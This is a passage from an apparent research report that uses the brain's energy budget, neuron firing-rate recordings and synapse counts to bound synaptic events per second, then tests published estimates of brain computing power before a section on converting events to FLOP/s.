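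Levy and Calvert's 3.6 watts make up 73 percent of the total. Because that figure includes white matter and the resting potentials of axons, the percentage measures something different from Yu and colleagues' 70 percent and does not confirm it.

Levy and Calvert also predicted how many successful transmissions make a neuron fire, and got about 2,500 by one method and 2,000 by another. If 16 billion cortical neurons each fire once a second, a round number close to Yu and colleagues' rate, and each spike takes 2,500 successful transmissions, there would be 4 × 10^13 successful transmissions per second. Spikes would arrive at the 164 trillion synapses 1.6 × 10^14 times per second, so about a quarter of these arrivals would succeed. Dividing 3.6 watts by these rates gives 2.2 × 10^-14 joules per arrival and 9 × 10^-14 joules per successful transmission. Both are well above the marginal figures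 in the previous section, partly because they include a share of the axons' resting energy.

The energy for computation alone comes to 2.5 × 10^-15 joules per successful transmission, or 30,000 ATP molecules. In Lennie's budget, pumping out the ions from one release takes about 140,000. Levy and Calvert's ratio of 35 to 1 therefore depends on an unusually low figure for these ion currents, at least at one spike per second. Balasubramanian thought their result formalized Attwell and Laughlin's earlier finding that spikes and their effects on receiving cells dominated the rodent budget. But he counted those effects as communication, and they include the excitatory currents that Levy and Calvert count as computation.

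Dividing only the 0.1 watts for computing by the usual 8 × 10^-15 joules per arrival gives a bound that is far too low, about 10^13 events per second in the cortex, because the energy per arrival includes the spike and the release of transmitter and the 0.1 watts does not. Dividing 0.1 watts by 2.5 × 10^-15 joules avoids this mismatch, but it only returns the 4 × 10^13 transmissions per second assumed at the start.

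The opposite mistake is to divide all 4.94 watts by the energy for computation alone. That allows 2 × 10^15 successful transmissions per second but leaves no energy for the spikes needed to cause them. The bound has to include the energy of both, whichever one does the computing.

The 0.1 watts is instead useful for judging how efficiently a neuron combines its inputs. Levy and Calvert calculate that a neuron gets about 10^8 times fewer bits from each joule than the physical optimum.

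## Checking the predicted rates against recorded neurons

Energy budgets put the average firing rate in the human cortex between 0.16 spikes per second (Lennie's best estimate) and 1.2 (calculated by Yu and colleagues). Most recorded averages are higher, partly because of how researchers find neurons to record and partly because they use smaller animals, whose spikes need less energy.

### Recordings from cats, monkeys and mice

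AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* (2015) relies mainly on a 1997 study by Baddeley and colleagues, who showed videos of natural scenes to three anaesthetised cats and two awake macaques. In the cats' primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, neurons averaged 3.96 spikes per second during the video and 2.45 during random visual noise. An earlier study of cats without anaesthetic had found 8.9, so the anaesthetic may have lowered the rate. In the macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a later visual area involved in recognising objects, neurons averaged 18 spikes per second during the video and 14 in front of a blank screen. The rates for the two species are not directly comparable because they come from different brain areas. For both species, the study used only neurons that responded to visual stimuli.

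In *Neural Activity in Barrel Cortex Underlying Vibrissa-Based Object Localization in Mice*, O'Connor, Peron and colleagues (2010) chose neurons without regard to whether they fired. They trained mice to locate a small pole with their whiskers and recorded from the barrel cortex, which receives signals from the whiskers. They used cell-attached recording, in which a glass pipette touches one cell at a time, so silent neurons were as easy to find as active ones.

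The 106 neurons averaged 7.35 spikes per second, but the median was only 1.54. Fourteen neurons were silent, 44 percent fired less than once per second, and the most active tenth produced about half of the spikes. Neurons in layers 2 and 3, near the surface, had a median rate of 0.18 and a mean of 3.0, while those deeper down in layer 5 had a median of 9.1 and a mean of 11.9.

A mean of 7.35 spikes per second is nearly twice the 4 in the rodent energy budgets. At the energy per spike that Howarth and colleagues calculated for rodents, signalling and resting potentials would together need about 34 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute. Rat cortex uses 33 to 50 in total, which would leave little or nothing for upkeep at the lower end of that range. The average rate across the whole rodent cortex is therefore probably lower than it was in these neurons. O'Connor and colleagues aimed their pipettes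 at the parts of the barrel cortex connected to the whiskers the mice were using, which may be busier than average. The task does not explain the high rate, because the population's average did not change significantly when the mice were not performing it.

### Why the mean matters

Suppose ten neurons fire at these rates, in spikes per second:

0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.85, 2, 6, 20

If ten neurons together produce 30 spikes per second, their mean rate is 3 spikes per second. Their median rate could still be 0.4, and multiplying that by ten would give a total of 4 spikes per second instead of 30. The energy bound limits the total, and therefore the mean, so a low median does not show that the cortex stays within its budget.

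An incomplete sample can shift the mean in either direction. In this example, the mean rises to 5.9 if an electrode misses the five slowest neurons and falls to 1.1 if it misses only the fastest one.

Real firing rates are also strongly skewed. Buzsáki and Mizuseki (2014), in *The log-dynamic brain*, a review of skewed distributions in the nervous system, report that the rates of individual cortical neurons span at least four orders of magnitude. In every region of the cerebral cortex studied by then, the rates of the main excitatory cells were roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. For such a distribution:

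mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of the rates. The mean is 1.6 times the median if σ is 1, and 7.4 times the median if σ is 2.

Buzsáki and Mizuseki found that neurons that fire quickly when an animal is awake also tend to fire quickly when it is asleep or in an unfamiliar place. So recording for longer does not remove the skew in firing rates.

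### Human recordings

*MTL neurons phase-lock to human hippocampal theta* (2024) used fine wires to record 1,854 neurons and small groups of neurons in volunteers with implanted brain electrodes while they moved through a virtual environment and performed memory tasks. Their firing rates were lognormally distributed, with a median of 2.0 spikes per second.

Two of the cortical areas give an idea of the mean firing rate. In a lognormal distribution, σ is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the upper quartile to the lower, divided by 1.35. In the superior temporal gyrus, which processes sound and speech, the median was 3.4 spikes per second and the quartiles were 1.4 and 8.6, which gives a σ of 1.35 and a mean of about 8.4. In the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead, the median was 2.0 and the quartiles were 0.9 and 4.9, which gives a mean of about 4.4.

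| Region | Neurons recorded | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat primary visual cortex, anaesthetised, during video | Responsive cells in 3 animals | – | 4.0 |
| Macaque inferior temporal cortex, during video | Responsive cells in 2 animals | – | 18 |
| Mouse barrel cortex | 106, chosen regardless of firing | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| Human superior temporal gyrus | 139 | 3.4 | about 8.4 (calculated) |
| Human orbitofrontal cortex | 193 | 2.0 | about 4.4 (calculated) |

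The mean firing rates recorded in humans are several times higher than any of the energy-based estimates. They are probably too high, because some of the recorded "neurons" are several cells whose spikes the researchers could not separate, and because recording wires of this kind tend to miss cells that rarely fire.

Surgeons have also begun to use Neuropixels, thin silicon probes that record from hundreds of points along their length. *Laminar organization of cellular microcircuits modulating human interictal epileptiform discharges* (2026) describes recordings from probes with 384 active contacts, inserted through the layers of the cortex during surgery on awake patients with epilepsy. The study examined how neurons fire around the brief abnormal discharges that occur between seizures. The recordings came from tissue that the surgeons were about to remove, which is a poor guide to the average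 firing rate in a healthy cortex.

*Optimal inter-electrode distances for maximizing single unit yield per electrode* (2026) reanalysed human Neuropixels recordings from the prefrontal cortex, but left out one of the three patients because the neurons fired so little. That was reasonable for a study of electrode spacing, but an average over the other two patients would overstate the typical firing rate. One of those two was also under general anaesthesia.

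### The neurons that electrodes miss

For decades, researchers mostly lowered a single metal electrode through the cortex until they found a neuron firing vigorously. Hundreds of neurons lie within about 50 micrometres of the electrode's tip, close enough to detect (Levenstein and Okun, 2022, *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*). The need to search despite this suggests that most neurons do not fire often.

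Silicon probes reduce this bias because researchers insert them without looking for active cells. But each contact picks up several neurons, and software has to separate them by the shapes of their spikes. This step, called spike sorting, needs many spikes from each neuron, so it can miss a cell that fires only a few times. Researchers also sometimes remove slow cells on purpose. For example, Buzsáki and Mizuseki show a set of rat recordings that leaves out neurons whose peak rate in a maze was below one spike per second.

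In 2006 Shoham and colleagues estimated that at least 90 percent of neurons are silent, meaning that ordinary electrodes would not detect them. Their estimate accounted for how far away an electrode can pick up a spike, and they noted that the share of silent neurons probably varies a great deal between brain regions.

Recordings made with methods that do not select for active neurons support part of this picture. *Experimental evidence for sparse firing in the neocortex* (Barth and Poulet, 2012) reviewed such recordings from sensory areas and concluded that a minority of neurons fire most of the spikes. It found the most firing in the middle and deep layers, and some silent cells near the surface. *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* (2008) found that a sound typically produced a high firing rate in only about 5 percent of neurons in the auditory cortex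 of awake rats.

The fraction is even smaller in the upper layers of the macaque's primary visual cortex. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* (2018) measured many neurons at once with a microscope, including quiet ones, and found that a given natural image drove only about 0.5 percent of them to at least half their maximum response.

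A neuron that doesn't respond to one image may respond to another, so none of this means that 90 percent of neurons never fire. Only 13 percent of the mouse neurons that O'Connor and colleagues recorded were silent. From the same data, Levenstein and Okun estimate that in a mouse's sensory cortex about 15 percent of neurons fire less than once in 100 seconds, another 25 percent fire less than once per second, and about 25 percent fire more than 10 times per second. They call the dark matter problem a "non-problem" because most of the missing neurons do fire, but too slowly for older methods to identify them.

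Their figures also allow a rough correction for silicon probes. Anatomy suggests that about twice as many neurons lie within range of a probe as the software identifies. The spikes that the software cannot assign to a neuron typically amount to 20 to 50 percent of those it can. If the unassigned spikes come from the missing neurons, then twice as many neurons produce 1.2 to 1.5 times as many spikes, and the true mean is 60 to 75 percent of the recorded one. The same correction would lower the mean for the human orbitofrontal cortex from 4.4 to about 3 spikes per second. The wires in that study may well miss a larger share of neurons than silicon probes do, and then the true mean would be even lower.

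### How AI Impacts reached 0.1 to 2 spikes per second

AI Impacts combined recordings with Lennie's energy budget. From the budget it took his 0.16 spikes per second for the cortex and judged that the true average was unlikely to be much above one. It then extended both figures to the whole brain, assuming that the energy a region uses is proportional to its volume multiplied by its firing rate. This gives:

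brain's rate = cortex's rate × cortex's share of volume ÷ cortex's share of energy

The cortex makes up 80 percent of the brain's volume and uses 44 percent of its energy. Scaling the cortical rate of 0.16 spikes per second to the whole brain therefore gives 0.16 × 0.80 ÷ 0.44, or 0.29 spikes per second. A cortical rate of one spike per second gives 1.82 for the whole brain, which AI Impacts treats as a probable upper limit.

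The two shares probably do not describe the same tissue. The 80 percent comes from a cortical volume of about 1,006 cubic centimetres, which presumably includes white matter, whereas Lennie's 44 percent is for a cortex of 475 cubic centimetres. Using the smaller volume lowers the cortex's share of brain volume to 38 percent and the results to 0.14 and 0.86. Neurons across the whole brain would then fire slightly less often than those in the cortex, instead of nearly twice as often. The formula also treats all energy use as varying with firing, although resting potentials and upkeep account for a large part of it.

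AI Impacts started from the average rates that Baddeley and colleagues recorded, roughly 3 to 18 spikes per second. It divided them by ten to allow for the 90 percent of neurons that Shoham and colleagues considered silent, and got 0.3 to 1.8. This range overlaps with the energy-based one, and AI Impacts settled on 0.1 to 2 spikes per second as its best guess. It described both lines of reasoning as relatively weak.

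Dividing by ten is probably too much, because it assumes that the undetected neurons never fire. In the mouse barrel cortex, the most active tenth of neurons fired half the spikes. Recording only that tenth would overstate the population's average by a factor of five. Dividing the cat and macaque averages by five gives about 0.5 to 3.6 spikes per second, so the recordings do not support an upper limit as low as 2 per second. However, the recordings come from animals with smaller brains, and the energy per spike suggests that human neurons fire less.

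AI Impacts also cites a 2005 study of rat cortex by Kerr and colleagues, in which single neurons fired less than 0.1 times per second without a stimulus. Part of that study used imaging, which at the time could reach only the upper layers of the cortex. O'Connor and colleagues found mostly slow neurons in those layers, so a rate measured there would be too low for the cortex as a whole.

### If human cortical neurons averaged 3 to 5 spikes per second

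If an unselective recording from healthy human cortex confirmed a mean of 3 to 5 spikes per second, Lennie's budget would be badly wrong. At his energy per spike, pumping ions for 3 spikes per second would take more than twice the ATP he estimates the cortex makes for all purposes. Even his estimate under favourable assumptions, 0.94 spikes per second, would be less than a third of the real rate.

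The updated budget, with 70 percent of cortical ATP for spikes and synapses and 1.7 × 10^9 ATP molecules per spike, would be too low by a factor of 2.4 to 4. Some of its inputs cannot account for a gap of that size, while others can:

| Change to the updated budget | Spikes per second per neuron |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 |
| All cortical ATP goes to spikes and synapses | 1.8 |
| 6 watts of ATP shared among 16 billion neurons | 1.9 |
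| Release probability of 0.25 instead of 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 8,600 synapses per neuron instead of 17,500 | 2.1 |
| 8,600 synapses and a release probability of 0.25 | 3.3 |
| Release probability of 0.1 | 3.7 |
| 8,600 synapses and a release probability of 0.1 | 4.9 |

Neither a larger share of the energy for signalling nor the highest supply estimate discussed earlier is enough. The most likely error would be in the energy per spike, which would have to fall from 1.7 × 10^9 to between 4 × 10^8 and 7 × 10^8 ATP molecules, close to the corrected figure for a rat. Half of this reduction is easy to accept because it comes from a lower synapse count, which is based on direct counts in human brains. The rest would require human synapses to release transmitter less often than Lennie assumed, but the studies of human tissue described earlier mostly suggest that they are more reliable and release more at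 a time.

A mean of 3 to 5 spikes per second would stay within the strict ceiling. At 3 × 10^-15 joules per arrival, the cortex's 4.75 watts allow about 5 spikes per second with Lennie's synapse count and about 10 with 164 trillion synapses.

The number of synaptic events would change much less than the firing rate. With 164 trillion synapses in the cortex, a firing rate of 3.3 spikes per second gives 5.4 × 10^14 events per second. The updated budget assumes twice as many synapses, so its lower rate of 1.2 spikes per second still gives 4 × 10^14.

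## Whole-brain totals and a test of published estimates

At Lennie's energy per event, the bound on synaptic events ranges from 5 × 10^13 to 9 × 10^14 per second, depending on how much ATP is counted. Newer measurements raise both ends of this range. The lower figure counts only the energy Lennie thought the cortex had left for spikes. The higher one assumes that synaptic events use all of the brain's ATP.

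| Energy counted | Watts of ATP | Joules per event | Events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex, Lennie's best estimate | 0.54 | 1.0 × 10^-14 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Cortex, Lennie's favourable assumptions | 2.0 | 6 × 10^-15 | 3 × 10^14 |
| Cortex, all ATP | 4.75 | 1.1 × 10^-14 | 4 × 10^14 |
| Whole brain, all ATP | 10.7 | 1.1 × 10^-14 | 9 × 10^14 |
| Cortex, 70% of ATP (Yu and colleagues), 2012 correction | 3.3 | 8 × 10^-15 | 4 × 10^14 |
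| Cortex, all ATP, 2012 correction | 4.75 | 8 × 10^-15 | 6 × 10^14 |
| Whole brain, 57% of ATP, 2012 correction | 6.1 | 8 × 10^-15 | 8 × 10^14 |
| Whole brain, all ATP, 2012 correction | 10.7 | 8 × 10^-15 | 1.3 × 10^15 |
| Whole brain, all ATP, lowest plausible energy per event | 10.7 | 3 × 10^-15 | 3.6 × 10^15 |

The 2012 correction applies to Lennie's human neuron the smaller excess of sodium that Howarth and colleagues used. The 57 percent is the average share for spikes and synapses across grey and white matter. Lennie's best estimate counts only the ATP used to pump ions, so its energy per event is slightly lower than his full figure.

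Of the totals that count all the ATP, only 3.6 × 10^15 is a strict ceiling.

### Other figures for the supply

*Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) gives 4.4 watts for the human cortex and 9.6 for the whole brain, a little less than the 4.75 and 10.7 watts in the table. Dividing 9.6 watts by Lennie's energy per event gives about 8 × 10^14 events per second, but this mixes two different values for the energy in an ATP molecule. The paper uses 0.4 electronvolts, or 6.4 × 10^-20 joules, while the energy per event is based on 8.3 × 10^-20 joules. At the paper's value, 9.6 watts is equivalent to 1.5 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second, more than the 1.3 × 10^20 equivalent to the table's 10.7 watts. At Lennie's 137,000 molecules per event, the paper's supply is enough for 1.1 × 10^15 events per second.

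*Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* gives the lowest recent figure for the whole brain's energy supply, 6.19 watts of ATP. The paper subtracts the 11 percent of glucose that the brain takes up but does not oxidise, and another 8.89 watts lost as heat. This supply supports 5 × 10^14 events per second at Lennie's energy per event and 8 × 10^14 with the 2012 correction. The choice of supply therefore changes the total by about a factor of two, compared with almost four for the energy per event.

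Karbowski's energy share per synapse, from *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains*, allows a check that does not start from the brain's total power. At Lennie's energy per event, this share is enough for 1.2 to 2.0 arrivals per second at each synapse. The cortex could then have 2 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^14 events per second with the 164 trillion synapses counted in the human neocortex, or 4 × 10^14 to 7 × 10^14 with Lennie's higher synapse density. The table's 4 × 10^14 for all cortical ATP falls between these results.

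### What changes in the cerebellum

The whole-brain totals treat the entire brain as cortex, but about four fifths of its neurons are in the cerebellum. Nearly all of these are granule cells, which are tiny and use very little energy. *Beyond synaptic plasticity* puts them at about 97.5 percent of the neurons of the main cerebellar types.

Multiplying a cortical neuron's energy use by the number of neurons in the brain therefore gives far too high a total. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* quotes 2.22 × 10^9 ATP molecules per second for a rodent cortical neuron, excluding upkeep. At that rate, the human brain's 86 billion neurons would use about 16 watts, one and a half times the brain's whole energy supply.

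According to Howarth and colleagues, a rat granule cell uses 1.32 × 10^8 ATP molecules per second for signalling and resting potentials. A Purkinje cell, the large neuron that carries the output of the cerebellar cortex, uses 62 times as much. A granule cell receives only about four excitatory inputs, but it has to maintain the resting potential of an axon about 4.5 millimetres long. That takes 71 percent of its signalling energy, while spikes take 10 percent.

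Once upkeep is included, spikes and synaptic transmission account for about 28 percent of the energy used by the whole cerebellar cortex, compared with 60 percent in the same researchers' budget for the cerebral cortex.

*Beyond synaptic plasticity* gives several reasons why a granule cell's signals need little energy. The axon has no side branches to lengthen it and is probably about as thin as it can be and still carry a spike. The cells also fire in short bursts, and perhaps only 1 percent of them are active at a time. Thinness saves less energy than the paper's wording may suggest. Doubling an axon's diameter quadruples its volume, as the paper points out, but the charge a spike moves depends on membrane area, which only doubles.

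Howarth and colleagues' results also make it possible to work out the energy of one synaptic event in the cerebellum:

1. Granule cells account for 67 percent of the signalling energy in the cerebellar cortex. Dividing 1.32 × 10^8 by 0.67 gives a total of 2.0 × 10^8 ATP molecules per second for each granule cell, including its share of what other cells use.
2. Doubling the granule cells' firing rate from 3 to 6 spikes per second raises the total by 17 percent. Each extra spike therefore uses about 1.1 × 10^7 ATP molecules, compared with 4.5 × 10^8 for a spike in the rat's cerebral cortex.
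3. A Purkinje cell has about 26,000 active inputs, and there are 274 granule cells for each Purkinje cell. Each granule cell therefore has about 95 active synapses onto Purkinje cells. If another 85 percent of the synapses are silent, the full number is about 630.
4. Dividing the energy of a spike by 95 gives 118,000 ATP molecules, or 9.8 × 10^-15 joules, per arrival at an active synapse. Dividing it by 630 gives 18,000 molecules, or 1.5 × 10^-15 joules.

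An event at an active synapse in the cerebellum thus uses about as much energy as one in the cortex. Cerebellar events appear to use less only if the count includes spikes arriving at silent synapses. These figures are rough because they leave out the granule cells' synapses onto inhibitory neurons.

Herculano-Houzel found that the cerebellum's glucose use rises in proportion to its number of neurons across rodents and primates, which gives some support for applying the rat figures to humans. At 3 spikes per second, 69 billion neurons would produce 2 × 10^13 events per second at active synapses, or 1.3 × 10^14 at all synapses. Howarth and colleagues warn that nobody has measured the granule cells' average firing rate well. *Beyond synaptic plasticity* uses a ratio of 1,000 granule cells per Purkinje cell, which would reduce both totals by almost three quarters.

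On these assumptions, the human cerebellum would use about 1.8 watts of ATP, including upkeep. The cortex uses 4.75 watts and white matter about 2.7, which leaves about 1.5 watts for the deeper parts of the brain. If those parts work like the cortex, they add at most about 1.3 × 10^14 events per second. With 4 × 10^14 in the cortex, the whole-brain total would be roughly 4 × 10^14 to 7 × 10^14 events per second. The table's figure of 8 × 10^14 is higher because it applies cortical rates to the whole brain and counts the energy used in white matter as also powering synapses.

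Silent synapses also raise the strict ceiling slightly. If 1.8 watts went to cerebellar events at 1.5 × 10^-15 joules each and the remaining 8.9 watts went to events at 3 × 10^-15 joules each, the ceiling would rise from 3.6 × 10^15 to 4.2 × 10^15 events per second.

### Synapse count and firing rate share one limit

Because the energy supply limits the product of synapse count and firing rate, a brain with more synapses has to have a lower average rate. At Lennie's energy per event, different combinations would need the following power, in watts of ATP:

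| Synapses in the brain | 0.1 spikes per second | 1 spike per second | 10 spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 3 × 10^14 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 34 |
| 10^15 | 1.1 | 11 | 110 |

An average of 10 spikes per second is barely possible with 10^14 synapses, but with 10^15 that rate would take ten times the available energy. Choosing the highest plausible value for each quantity separately can therefore give a total that exceeds the brain's energy budget.

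The limit on the product is not quite constant, because part of a spike's energy does not depend on how many synapses it reaches:

power = firing rate × (neurons × A + synapses × p × q)

With the corrected human values and Lennie's synapse density, each spike per second in the average cortical neuron takes 2.7 watts, so 4.75 watts would support at most about 1.8 spikes per second. With 164 trillion synapses, each spike per second takes 1.6 watts, and the maximum rate is 3.0 spikes per second. Halving the number of synapses thus raises the maximum rate by about 70 percent rather than doubling it, and the maximum number of events falls from about 6 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^14 per second.

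A limit on the firing rate also applies only to the neuron and synapse counts used to calculate it. Sandberg writes that more than 3.1 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the brain normally does. That figure comes from Lennie and applies to 19 billion cortical neurons with 17,500 synapses each, which would produce 10^15 synaptic events per second at that rate. Elsewhere in the same discussion, Sandberg uses about 8,000 synapses per neuron. At 3.1 spikes per second, 10^11 neurons with 8,000 synapses each would produce 2.5 × 10^15 synaptic events per second.

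### Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith estimated that 10^13 to 10^15 "spikes through synapses" occur per second, by multiplying 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by an average rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. The experts he consulted tended to use average rates of 1 to 10 spikes per second. He chose a lower range because he gave most weight to estimates based on energy use, and because Lennie's estimate of 0.94 came from assumptions that all favour a high rate.

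He also suggested, in a note, that energy limits might rule out some combinations of synapse count and firing rate, such as 10,000 synapses per neuron with a high average rate. But he calculated his range as if the two quantities were independent.

The top of the range comes from 10^15 synapses at one spike per second. At Lennie's energy per event, this needs 11.4 watts, slightly more than the brain's entire ATP supply. With the 2012 correction, it needs 8 watts, or about 75 percent of the supply. That fits under a strict ceiling but exceeds the roughly 6 watts that spikes and synapses probably get. The brain could fit 10^15 events per second within 6 watts only if no more than about a third of arriving spikes released transmitter, instead of the half that Lennie assumed.

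Carlsmith thought an average of 10 spikes per second was possible, though less likely, and noted that it would raise his high-end estimates tenfold. Those estimates would then start from 10^16 synaptic events per second, which would require 110 watts at Lennie's energy per event and 30 watts at the lowest plausible energy. The brain could average 10 spikes per second only if its number of synapses were near the bottom of Carlsmith's range, so the upper estimate for events per second should stay near 10^15.

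The bottom of the range, 10^13 events per second, looks too low. At Lennie's energy per event, that many events would use about 0.1 watts, or 1 percent of the brain's ATP. If spikes and synapses use 6 watts, each event would have to use about 7 million ATP molecules, more than 50 times Lennie's figure. Even Lennie's pessimistic budget for the cortex supports five times as many events. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the ceiling because it depends on knowing how much energy goes to signalling, which the ceiling does not.

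AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses a narrower range of synapse counts. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second, a measure of how fast a computer can move information along the links of a large network. The article counts each spike crossing a synapse as one traversal. It multiplies 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second to get 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 events per second.

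The top of that range needs 7.3 watts at Lennie's energy per event, or 5.2 watts with the 2012 correction. Both figures are within the brain's supply, but only the corrected figure is within the 6 watts for spikes and synapses. The article reaches a lower maximum than Carlsmith, despite allowing twice the firing rate, because its upper estimate of the number of synapses is less than a third of Carlsmith's.

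### The power that earlier estimates need

Carlsmith collected the inputs to many earlier estimates of the brain's computing power. Multiplying each estimate's events per second by the energy per event gives the ATP power the brain would need. The watts in the table are this report's own calculations, using unrounded values of Lennie's energy per event (1.14 × 10^-14 joules), the 2012 correction (8 × 10^-15) and the lowest plausible figure (3 × 10^-15).

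The estimates come from several fields. Robert Freitas works on nanotechnology, Max Tegmark is a physicist, Rahul Sarpeshkar designs analog circuits and Nick Bostrom is a philosopher. Martins and colleagues (2012) added up separate figures for different types of neurons and brain regions, while the others multiplied one synapse count by one rate.

| Estimate | Synapses × rate | Events per second | Watts, Lennie | Watts, 2012 correction | Watts, lowest |
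|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas 1996 | 10^13 × 10 | 10^14 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Tegmark 2017 | 10^15 × 1 | 10^15 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Sarpeshkar 2010 | 2.4 × 10^14 × 5 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Sarpeshkar 1997 | 2.4 × 10^14 × 7.5 | 1.8 × 10^15 | 20 | 14 | 5 |
| Martins and colleagues 2012 | summed by region | 4.3 × 10^15 | 49 | 35 | 13 |
| Merkle 1989, synapse count | 10^15 × 10 | 10^16 | 110 | 80 | 30 |
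| Kurzweil 1999 | 10^14 × 200 | 2 × 10^16 | 230 | 160 | 60 |
| Bostrom 1998 | 5 × 10^14 × 100 | 5 × 10^16 | 570 | 400 | 150 |

The brain has about 11 watts of ATP available. At Lennie's energy per synaptic event, Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate exceeds that budget but fits within the 20 watts of glucose power, so using the glucose figure would wrongly make the estimate seem possible.

The test covers only the number of events. Some of the estimates then multiply that number by several operations or bits per event, as Sarpeshkar did in 2010 with about 50 FLOPs, but this does not change the power the events need.

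### Which results survive cheaper events

Merkle's synapse-count estimate, Kurzweil's estimate and Bostrom's are too high at every plausible energy per event. At Merkle's 10^16 events per second, 10.7 watts provides only about 13,000 ATP molecules per event. Charging the 5.7 micrometres of thin axon between one synapse and the next takes roughly that many, so almost nothing would be left for releasing transmitter or for currents in the receiving cell. Kurzweil's estimate allows 6,400 molecules per event, about half of what the axon alone needs, and Bostrom's allows 2,600. Even if every event used only the cerebellum's average of 1.5 × 10^-15 joules, Merkle's count would need 15 watts.

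Kurzweil's and Bostrom's estimates fail because their firing rates are too high. Kurzweil's 2005 book explains a similar total with a reset time of five milliseconds, which gives a maximum rate of 200 spikes per second, not an average. At Lennie's energy per event, all the brain's ATP would support about 9 spikes per second with Kurzweil's 10^14 synapses and about 2 with Bostrom's 5 × 10^14.

The chip designer Carver Mead estimated in 1990 that the brain performs 10^16 operations per second, the same total as Merkle's. But his stated inputs, 10^16 synapses and 10 impulses per second, multiply to 10^17. Carlsmith noticed that something in the estimate seemed wrong. Both totals exceed the brain's energy budget, since at Lennie's energy per event 10^16 would take 110 watts and 10^17 would take more than 1,100.

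The estimate from Martins and colleagues, 4.3 × 10^15 events per second, is very unlikely to be right, but the strict ceiling does not clearly exclude it. At typical energies per event, it would require three to five times the available power. At the lowest plausible energy, it would require 13 watts, or about 10 if the rate is reduced by their stated error of 0.86 × 10^15. Allowing for silent synapses in the cerebellum also raises the ceiling to 4.2 × 10^15, close to their estimate. For the brain to reach the estimated rate, nearly all its ATP would have to go to synaptic events, and about nine tenths of arrivals in the cortex would have to fail.

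Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate needs more than the whole supply at Lennie's energy per event, but with the 2012 correction it needs about 90 percent and becomes possible. His 1997 estimate is still too high after the correction and fits the whole supply only if each event uses less energy. However, its rate of 7.5 spikes per second and its synapse count both describe the cortex, which has only 4.75 of the 10.7 watts, and the estimate needs 5.4 watts even at the lowest plausible energy per event.

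Tegmark's 10^15 equals the top of Carlsmith's range, so the same results apply. At Lennie's energy per event, it would take about 7 percent more energy than the supply, which is well within the uncertainty, and with the correction it fits within the supply. But both it and Sarpeshkar's 2010 figure are above the total for the brain's regions, 4 × 10^14 to 7 × 10^14 events per second.

Freitas's estimate passes the energy test easily, but the test checks only the product of synapse count and firing rate, so passing does not show that either input is right. His low synapse count offset his high firing rate. He assumed 10^10 neurons with 1,000 synapses each, or 10^13 synapses, while researchers have since counted about 16 times as many in the neocortex alone. With that count, 164 trillion, his 10 spikes per second would need 19 watts at Lennie's energy per event.

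### Estimates that count something else

An estimate with a low number of operations can still exceed the energy budget. John von Neumann's 1958 estimate, one of the lowest Carlsmith lists, was about 10^11 bits per second. It assumed 10^10 nerve cells, each with about 14 distinct impressions per second. If every impression were a spike in a neuron like Lennie's, the brain would need 28 watts, or 20 watts with the 2012 correction. Each spike would reach 17,500 synapses, for a total of 2.5 × 10^15 synaptic events per second.

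At the other extreme, Paul Thagard counted proteins and Jack Tuszynski counted changes inside microtubules, and each arrived at about 10^21 operations per second. The synaptic bound doesn't apply to these estimates, because a protein can change shape many times without a spike arriving. But the brain uses about 1.3 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second, so even if it used ATP for nothing else, there would be only one molecule for every eight operations. Most of the operations would have to run on random thermal motion or on energy that an earlier reaction had stored.

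## Converting synaptic events into FLOP per second

The energy budget supports roughly 4 × 10^14 to 7 × 10^14 synaptic events per second in the whole brain. To compare this rate with a computer's speed, we also need to know how many FLOPs it takes to reproduce the effect of one event. Energy measurements do not give this number. It depends on which details of a neuron matter to what the brain can do, and neuroscientists disagree about that.

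Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOPs per event. With his 10^13 to 10^15 events per second, this gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, a ten-thousandfold range. The energy-based event totals narrow the range to between 4 × 10^14 and 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, a factor of 175. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the FLOPs per event.

He asked how much computing power would be enough to do everything the brain does, given the right software. He compared this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge, though a better design might need fewer.

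### One addition per event

In the simplest model, each synapse has a weight, which is how much one arriving spike changes the receiving neuron's voltage. When a spike arrives, the model adds the weight to the voltage, which takes one FLOP.

Artificial neural networks use two operations per input, one to multiply it by a weight and one to add the result. A spike is either present or absent, so it doesn't need the multiplication. The inputs in an artificial network are also more like firing rates than single spikes. A neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate, so two operations per rate are fewer than two per spike.

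The addition does not have to be very precise. Carlsmith cites estimates of 6 to 7 bits of precision for a neuron's voltage and at least 4.7 bits for a synapse's strength. He guesses that 8-bit operations would be enough, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32 bits.

This model leaves out the randomness of transmitter release. A simulation could include it by drawing a random number for each arrival, which the computer scientist Paul Christiano expects to take little computation. Most network models omit the randomness. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter considers it an open question whether the brain controls this randomness in ways that would take more computation to reproduce.

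### Sarpeshkar's 50 FLOPs and the cost of learning

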